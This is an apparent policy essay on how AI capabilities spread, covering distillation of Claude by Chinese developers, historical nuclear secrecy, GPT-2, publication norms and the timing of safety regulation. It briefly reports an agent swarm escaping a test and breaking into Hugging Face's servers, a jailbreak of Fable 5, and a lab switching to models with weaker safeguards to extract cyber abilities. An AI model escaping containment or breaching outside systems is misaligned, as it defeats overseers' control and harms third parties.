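Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger counts. It calls Z.ai by its Chinese name, Zhipu.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
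| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | none reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | | |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges overlap with the 28.8 million that Anthropic reported in June, so the two figures should not be added together.

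These figures measure traffic, only part of which became training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, without telling those customers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

The US government made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy for developing AI.

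Some details in this advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of the list. The advisory also claims that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's account of Moonshot names only its Opus models. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, so it had little time to use such data.

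China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. When Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm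 lack substance*. Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang's request for comment.

Both governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. LawAI notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, has called it a "vital part" of making open models. Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts and the scale of the copying, and the commerce ministry's published reply did not address the accounts.

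### How much ability passes this way?

Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives figures for a small open-weight model with three billion weights. Training it on reasoning written out by commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training it on questions and answers alone raised the score to only 3%. The reasoning helped much less on MATH, a harder set, where the model scored 12% to 16% with it and 11% with questions and answers alone.

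The jump on GSM8K probably overstates what the small model learned. Its starting score of below 1% suggests it rarely gave answers in the expected form, and Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same model scores about 78%. Training on the teachers' outputs may mostly have helped it use ability it already had. The experiment is also a poor guide to what Moonshot or Alibaba would gain, because their models are already strong.

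Some people who work on such models think distillation matters less than the American government says. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils models, argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point for later training, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. It adds that Chinese companies could pay experts in China to write similar data, but distillation is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would set some companies back temporarily and hurt the independent ones most.

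After the February accusations, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model, V4, while Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. DeepSeek's traffic in July was about 80 times as large, but V4-Pro was already out.

A shortage of computing power gives these companies a strong reason to distil. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes distillation to export controls that have left China with a large and growing compute deficit. A follower that distils gets some of the benefit of the leader's chips without owning them. But Anthropic, which supports the controls, says that collecting and using answers on this scale also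 takes advanced chips. If so, the controls limit distillation but can't prevent it.

Moonshot may not have developed Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at network attacks on its own, even though Anthropic filters cyber requests. Anthropic found that distilling a model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

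Mythos Preview is a rough test of whether competitors catch up more slowly when they can't query a model. It was never on general sale, and Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil it, yet GLM-5.3 matched it at building exploits after about five months, which is no longer than usual. One reason may be that Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3, collected answers on cyber tasks from the best model of another leading American company. Withholding one model achieves little while a rival sells a comparable one.

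Followers might gain more from an AGI's work than from imitating its answers. Alibaba used Claude to help design models and build their training environments, and SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. A company with access to an AGI could ask it to do much of the research needed to build another. The AGI's developer could forbid this, but many of the requests would look like ordinary programming.

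### Making copying harder

Developers can refuse to sell access in some countries, check customers' identities and ban accounts whose traffic looks like systematic copying. They can also hide a model's reasoning. Claude now shows a summary of it, and *The Distillation Game* found that summaries still help train a student model, but less than the full text does. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see how the model reached an answer.

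The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm a legitimate customer who is wrongly suspected and relies on them.

Stronger safeguards have stopped at least one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities, but gave up after the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A developer therefore has to protect its older models too, and depends on its competitors to protect theirs.

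Uren doubts that the US government can do much. Many ordinary users in China also pay for unauthorised access to American models, so the sellers would stay in business even if AI developers stopped buying. In April the government promised to share information, help develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In June it reportedly considered putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but decided against it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren thinks the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably would have stopped distillation, but only because it effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

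### Wide access or a closed laboratory

An AGI sold to the public would be the easiest to copy. Any of its millions of accounts could belong to a rival, and the developer might have to keep the weights in many data centres to serve them all.

Keeping the AGI inside the company would keep rivals from seeing its answers, but the company would still have to guard the weights. If thousands of copies were doing research, many machines would hold the weights and many employees might need access to them. Fewer outsiders would also look for faults. Amazon reported the jailbreak of Fable 5 two days after its release, whereas METR could study Anthropic's internal models only because Anthropic gave it access.

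Selling to selected customers is a compromise. About 200 firms had access to Mythos Preview by early June, enough to expose it to a good deal of outside use, and Anthropic could vet each of them. For an AGI, this could keep followers from training their own models on its outputs for some months, provided that no rival sold a similar system. It would not protect the weights from a state, which could attack the company however few customers it had.

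## Can the methods be kept secret or unpublished?

Even if nobody copies an AGI's weights or its answers, rivals may learn how its developers made it and train their own. A company can try to prevent this by keeping its methods secret. The company doesn't need anyone else's consent, but its staff must stay quiet, and the secret lasts only until somebody else finds the same methods. The researchers in a field can also agree not to publish certain results. Such an agreement can cover discoveries that several groups are about to make, but a single group that refuses to join can ruin it.

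Before the Second World War, physicists tried to agree not to publish nuclear research, and during the war the US government kept the atomic bomb secret. Historians now know enough to estimate roughly how much time each attempt gained.

### Szilard's campaign, 1939–40

Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, when he thought of the chain reaction. In this reaction, a neutron strikes a nucleus and makes it release two more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that scientific secrecy was wrong.

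News that uranium nuclei could split, or fission, reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep research on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might send a cable later if American physicists agreed on secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

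By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have their papers held back. Their friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised their support.

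Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone would keep a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken news report had also led them to think that Americans had already announced their result. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments. The Columbia group then gave up and published too, so Szilard's plan delayed the American results by a few weeks and did not delay the French ones.

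Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. Even if it had, it might not have gained much time, because German scientists had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves.

Szilard had more success in 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but agreed when a senior colleague asked too. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. In June two physicists at Berkeley unwittingly published the first step of that process. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised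 authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date.

Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without government help. Refusing was harder because France was falling to the German army, and Breit needed only a few editors to agree.

The carbon figure may have been the most valuable of these secrets. German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard concludes more cautiously that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

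### The Manhattan Project and the Soviet bomb

From 1942 the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and told most of its workers only what their own jobs required. It still opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Germany and Japan heard rumours but never got a spy inside. The Soviet Union got several, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, who passed on the design of the plutonium bomb.

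The secrecy around fission research also hinted at the work it was meant to hide. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, warned Stalin about the bomb after noticing that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing.

Soviet physicists could work out a good deal about the atomic bomb for themselves. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian David Holloway explains that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, started from a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, on how to calculate the amount of uranium a bomb needs. By 1941 they had estimated it at 10 kilograms. Peierls had published the paper and later recalled wondering whether he should.

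The stolen information had little effect until the Soviet government wanted a bomb. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the head of the secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project still employed at most about a thousand people in early 1945. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, which had more than 600,000 people by 1951.

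The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and the bomb was almost identical to the first American one. OSTI estimates that spying saved at least 12 to 18 months, and the National Security Archive estimates a year or two. Without spies, the Soviet Union would therefore have needed perhaps five to six years instead of four.

Other things took up most of that time. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough uranium. A hundred tons of uranium oxide that its scientists found hidden in Germany reportedly saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. Problems with the first reactor for making plutonium then closed it for a year, which delayed the project by about as much time as spying had saved.

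American officials badly misjudged how long the United States would be the only country with the atomic bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that guesses after Japan's surrender ranged from two years to never. The first Soviet test came nearly three years sooner than US experts had predicted, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Houghton's dissertation on American intelligence puts the error at almost four years. The Franck Report's estimate of three or four years was much closer.

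### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold an AI model because of its dangers. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news articles. It described the model in a paper but did not release the full version's weights, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, comments and product reviews. Over the following months it released larger and larger versions while it and others looked for signs of misuse. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

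In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version. They wanted to show that withholding the model was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they assembled a similar collection from the web. They adapted the published code of Grover, a model researchers at the University of Washington built to study fake news.

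The staged release therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for about six months. OpenAI published its own in November and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. The episode is a weak test of withholding a dangerous model, because GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous. It does show how quickly secrecy fails when the method is published and students can afford the computing. Affordable computing would be much less of a problem for the first developers of an AGI, since very few organisations could pay for the training run.

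### When does publication help defenders?

Critics of OpenAI argued that publishing is safer, because attackers will find dangerous methods anyway and defenders need to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace this argument to computer security, where it often holds. Software flaws are fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know of them. A programmer can often fix one within weeks, and the fix reaches many users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the argument also holds for AI research.

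On the attackers' side, they consider whether the attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication and whether they can use it. Publication matters most to those in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who are able to apply a discovery but not to make it. Different parts of a publication help different people:

| What researchers publish | Who gains most |
|---|---|
| The scientific idea | Strong researchers who had not quite found it |
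| The code | Weaker groups that could not write it from the paper |
| The trained weights | Groups that cannot afford the training run |

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the danger, whether a defence exists and how much it would cost to adopt widely. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace such locks, one building at a time, with systems that had no master key. Publishing instructions for enriching uranium would be worse still, because they don't help anyone build a shelter against nuclear weapons.

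Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to resemble the locks more often than the software. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software update can't change that. Software that detects artificial speech would help only if it ran on private calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

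For an AGI built with existing techniques, this framework suggests that keeping the methods secret would mainly hold back developers with plenty of chips but less experience, perhaps including a state that had just decided to build an AGI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably find each other's improvements on their own, and a small company could not use them without a large data centre.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is useful for designing a norm, but less useful to a company that knows others won't follow the norm, as Szilard knew after Joliot-Curie's reply. Such a company may still gain a few months by withholding its results, but it cannot keep the rest of the field from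 discovering them.

### The influenza papers of 2011–12

Biologists tried to withhold part of a result after the research was finished. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each changed the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both groups wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

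In December the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and the exact mutations. The next month leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The board's plan depended on giving the missing details to the health officials and vaccine researchers who needed them, but nobody had a workable way to do this. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and the details would probably have leaked. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final version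 to *Science*. The papers appeared in May and June, roughly five and six months after the board's request.

Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers had read both manuscripts. By the time anyone considered secrecy, too many people knew what the groups had done. In 2014 the US government moved the decision earlier by halting funding for such experiments. It resumed funding in 2017 with rules for reviewing them before they began. An equivalent rule for AI would apply before a training run, when there is not yet a model or result that could be stolen or leaked.

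### Closed laboratories and open ones

Most leading AI developers published freely until a few years ago. Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Google published a description of the Transformer that year, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. By 2023 OpenAI had stopped disclosing how it trained its best models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

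Several Chinese developers have become more open in the meantime. DeepSeek's paper on R1 explained how it trained the model to reason and listed approaches that had failed, which can save a rival months of work. The training relied on a method DeepSeek had published a year earlier. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the developer doesn't need a second large model to judge them. In 2025 Moonshot described how it kept the training of Kimi K2 stable over 15.5 trillion pieces of text. Large training runs depend on this kind of practical knowledge, which American companies now rarely share.

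Bostrom's paper helps explain why a company would give such things away. Talented researchers like to work where they can publish, because it builds their reputations. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when an idea spreads. For example, a mine owner profits from a better way of digging even if other mines use it too. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it can earn money when people run its free models.

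Because of this openness, an American company that keeps a method secret may keep its advantage only until a Chinese developer finds and publishes an equivalent. The developers who publish are usually some months behind, so the public literature is probably at least that far behind the best private methods. But the public literature keeps improving, and anyone building an AGI can start from it.

Bostrom considers the near-term effects of openness mostly good, because ideas spread to more people who can use them. He worries more about the period just before somebody builds a very advanced AI. For example, a leading developer that is six months ahead could spend four months on safety tests and still finish first. If open publication has cut its lead to two months, it must skip some of the tests or let a rival overtake it. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep all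 the benefits of AI for itself.

Gan's model of three companies seemed to count against Bostrom's concern, since the race slowed when all of them published immediately. But in that case, no company could get ahead by hurrying. Today's partial openness can narrow the leader's margin and still leave a large prize for coming first. Bostrom's concern therefore seems closer to the present situation, although the leading companies are already so close that more secrecy might not restore much of a margin.

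Companies can also be open about some things and not others. Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques and disclosing an organisation's goals are plausibly good in both the short and long run. He also favours letting outsiders supervise a project's plans and contribute to its safety work.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently had to choose whether to publish or withhold discoveries made by their own models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. For certain lattices with a regular structure, the attack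 would let a quantum computer solve the underlying problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack does not break the two US standards built on lattices, although they expect others to improve it. Publishing the attack had clear advantages for defenders, because cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them, and few organisations yet depended on the affected systems.

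By contrast, the companies have withheld details of another set of findings. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses privately to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected systems and do not intend to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

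The companies are also adding safeguards to prevent their models, both internal and commercial, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These limits could hinder cryptographers who test systems to improve them. The companies themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

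In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this is a danger for which a defence exists but spreads slowly. The newer standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, but everyone has to switch to them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. In 2024, US standards officials proposed allowing the older systems until 2035. Publishing the methods now would give attackers years to use them against everyone who had not switched.

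The secret probably won't last that long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, and the companies point out that other countries have research laboratories too. The announcement may also help a rival, because it reveals that the weaknesses are mathematical and that an AI model can find them, which is a good reason to use a model on the same problem. But without some announcement, few organisations would have hurried to replace their encryption.

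Officials' conflicting statements also made it hard for outsiders to judge the danger. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. A bank or hospital cannot judge the danger for itself, because it doesn't know which of its systems the weaknesses affect.

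### What outsiders can no longer see

Published research used to give outsiders some idea of what AI companies were doing. As the companies publish less, regulators and independent evaluators depend on what the companies choose to show them. For example, Anthropic may have had good reason for its redactions from METR's assessment, but readers can't check.

Employees who work with evaluators have to decide what they may share. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation, published in August, into how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

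OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as insisting that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not give details.

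The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

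Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules for how staff handle those secrets, and well-meaning employees can break such rules. The dismissals may still discourage others. In their letter, the three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the case to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

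If that happened, OpenAI would lose some of the openness that Bostrom considers most clearly desirable and gain little protection from rivals. METR can examine a model's behaviour under a confidentiality agreement without publishing the training recipe. A company that wanted to protect its methods and still let others check its safety would need clear written rules on what evaluators may see, and a way for staff found to have broken those rules to appeal.

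### What is left to keep secret?

The US government has tested how far a small team can get using only public knowledge. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no nuclear weapons experience to design a bomb without access to secrets. They had a credible design in about two and a half years. They could not have built the bomb without uranium or plutonium, which governments guard far more successfully than ideas.

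An AGI made with existing techniques would start from a similar position, with the general method already published and the chips hard to get. Its developers could still hide details such as how they selected and mixed the data, which tasks they used for reinforcement learning, how they handled unstable training and which promising ideas had failed. Even if these details made training three times as efficient, keeping them secret would delay a follower with the same budget by only about ten months, as estimated earlier. The delay would be shorter if someone revealed them. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, does not let employers enforce agreements that forbid staff to join a competitor. Trade secret law still applies to people who move, but it is hard to prove that someone used what they remembered.

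The finished product can also reveal the method. American scientists designed the hydrogen bomb around the idea of strongly compressing its fuel. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argue that Soviet scientists may have learned this from the fallout of the first American test, and found that British scientists did learn it from the fallout of a Soviet test. An AI model's answers can reveal methods too. When developers began showing some of their models' written reasoning, anyone could see how the models checked and corrected their work.

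The developers could also try to hide their success. This secret might seem more valuable than the methods, since Stalin gave the bomb his full support only after Hiroshima. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1994 that once the bomb's existence was known, the Soviet Union was bound to get one with or without spies. A company that used its AGI only internally would give rivals no proof that AGI was possible, although they might notice unexplained discoveries or unusually large chip purchases, much as Flerov noticed the missing papers.

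However, companies have strong reasons to announce success, because they want customers, investors and recruits. Anthropic publicised its proof of the Riemann hypothesis while the model that helped find it was still unreleased, and OpenAI's president talked of AGI on the day GPT-6 Astra went on sale. Silence would also do less to hold back rivals than it could have in 1945. The Soviet atomic bomb project was a small laboratory effort before Hiroshima, but the main rivals of any company that builds an AGI are already spending tens of billions of dollars a year because they believe they can build one too.

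## When should the safety discussion take place?

Discussing the safety of an AGI can mean finding out how to make it do what people intend, or agreeing on rules for those who build it. The main reason to start before anyone has an AGI is that both can take years, while large rivals tend to catch up with the first developer within months, and secrecy delays them only a little longer. The main reason to wait is that people understand a technology better once they can see it, and if they start earlier they may prepare for the wrong one.

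### Understanding that comes too late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people might understand their machines too late. They can always criticise a machine in principle, but if it works much faster than people can think, the criticism may have no effect until long after it matters. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. Although the owner could switch the machines off at any time, he could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unwanted bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

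Wiener reported that a program that learned to play checkers could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. That doesn't require settling everything in advance, but it does require starting the safety discussion well before anyone finishes an AGI.

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued more specifically against waiting until AGI arrives to work out how to make it safe, as many people were content to do. If prosaic AGI is possible, he wrote, researchers may already know what kind of system they will have to make safe. Building it would, by definition, reveal no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. It would give researchers a system to experiment on, which might make their work several times more efficient. But if they had no idea how to make it safe beforehand, they probably still wouldn't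 know afterwards.

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by starting before they know the details. Suppose the AGI might have one of several designs, each needs a completely different safety method, and the most likely design has probability *q*. Researchers who prepare for that design have probability *q* of doing useful work, so waiting until they know the design makes their work at most 1/*q* times as productive. With three equally likely designs, nine years of work beforehand would be worth three years of work afterwards, on average. Researchers would struggle to get those three years once an AGI existed and rivals were a few months behind.

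Early work on safety also helps if the results are discouraging. Strong evidence that nobody could make a prosaic AGI safe would give developers a reason to agree on another approach, and they would need time to reach that agreement.

Christiano's own early research proved useful later. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, a very different kind of system. The method didn't solve the whole problem, because a model trained this way can learn to please its judges without helping them.

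### Laws take longer than followers do

Suppose the first duties under a rule take effect *T* months after its first draft, and followers release their systems *L* months after the first developers. For the rule to apply by the time the followers release theirs, lawmakers must have a first draft at least *T* − *L* months before the first developers' release.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The table compares this timeline with other measures, using the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI found for open-weight models in 2026.

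| Measure | Period counted | *T* | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal to first duties | 51 months | 44 to 47 months |
| California's frontier AI law | First bill (SB 1047, vetoed in 2024) to SB 53 taking effect | 23 months | 16 to 19 months |
| SAFE AI Act | Passage to the start of most measures | 18 months | 11 to 14 months |
| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's call to both models going offline | 1 day | None |

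The figure for the SAFE AI Act leaves out the time Congress would need to pass it. Even if Congress had passed it on the day an AGI came out, open-weight versions would probably have been available for about a year before most of the Act's measures took effect.

The June order shows that a government can act much faster in an emergency. But officials had to improvise using borrowed export powers and disputed evidence. To act quickly and well, a government needs suitable powers and people who can judge the evidence, and both take time to arrange.

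A late law can still be useful because it can bind developers from then on, though it can't recall weights they have already published. Lawmakers can also change a bill during debate. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. If work on the law had started only after ChatGPT's release, the duties would probably have come even later.

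Faster AI research makes the mismatch worse. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimates Anthropic's now do, 18 months bring as much progress as three years did before. Legislatures have not sped up. Wiener described the same difficulty as arising whenever two parties that work at very different speeds have to act together.

### The case for waiting

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who were fairly optimistic that AI would turn out safe without a special effort: Christiano, Rohin Shah, Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student. According to Shah's later summary, they found the traditional arguments for catastrophe unconvincing, expected to solve safety problems more easily once they had evidence from powerful systems, and thought that AI developers would want to solve them.

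In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that researchers would learn from stronger systems, for example, whether models behave well only until they can get away with behaving badly, and whether people could supervise them by simple means. Clearer evidence would also persuade more people, and nobody wants to build an AI that destroys what they value. But he didn't recommend waiting. He guessed that failing to make AI do what people want would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that serious work in advance might halve that loss.

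In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recommended waiting because people would know more later and would have more resources if they saved them. He argued that useful work on a technology's problems usually starts from concrete designs, and there were none for AGI. He compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not have known where to begin, and founding a field of study for it would have been absurd. He also worried that if people heard warnings for decades and nothing happened, they would ignore the warnings when the danger was real.

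Hanson's case depends on how far away AGI is and whether it would arrive suddenly. He thought it was at least a century away. He accepted that if AGI could appear all at once in any year, with an average wait of 200 years, the yearly chance of about 0.5% would justify preparing now. But he expected progress to come in many small steps, as it has with most inventions, so people would see AGI approaching and could start preparing when it was close.

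Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made a similar point in 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Hanson said that people should build a field shortly before they need it, not that they should wait for a finished AGI. His argument favours starting now if AGI is a few years away, and the progress of the past seven years makes a century look like far too long an estimate. There are also concrete systems to study, which was his other condition.

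*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* points out that little would be left to discuss if people waited until working AGI code was on a public website. They would have to persuade the whole world not to run it. They also might not learn how to fix an AGI by seeing it misbehave.

The worry about writing rules too early has proved more justified. California's legislators chose a compute threshold for SB 53 that made sense for the models they knew, but within a year of the law taking effect, the threshold did not cover most of Anthropic's new models.

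### Collingridge's dilemma

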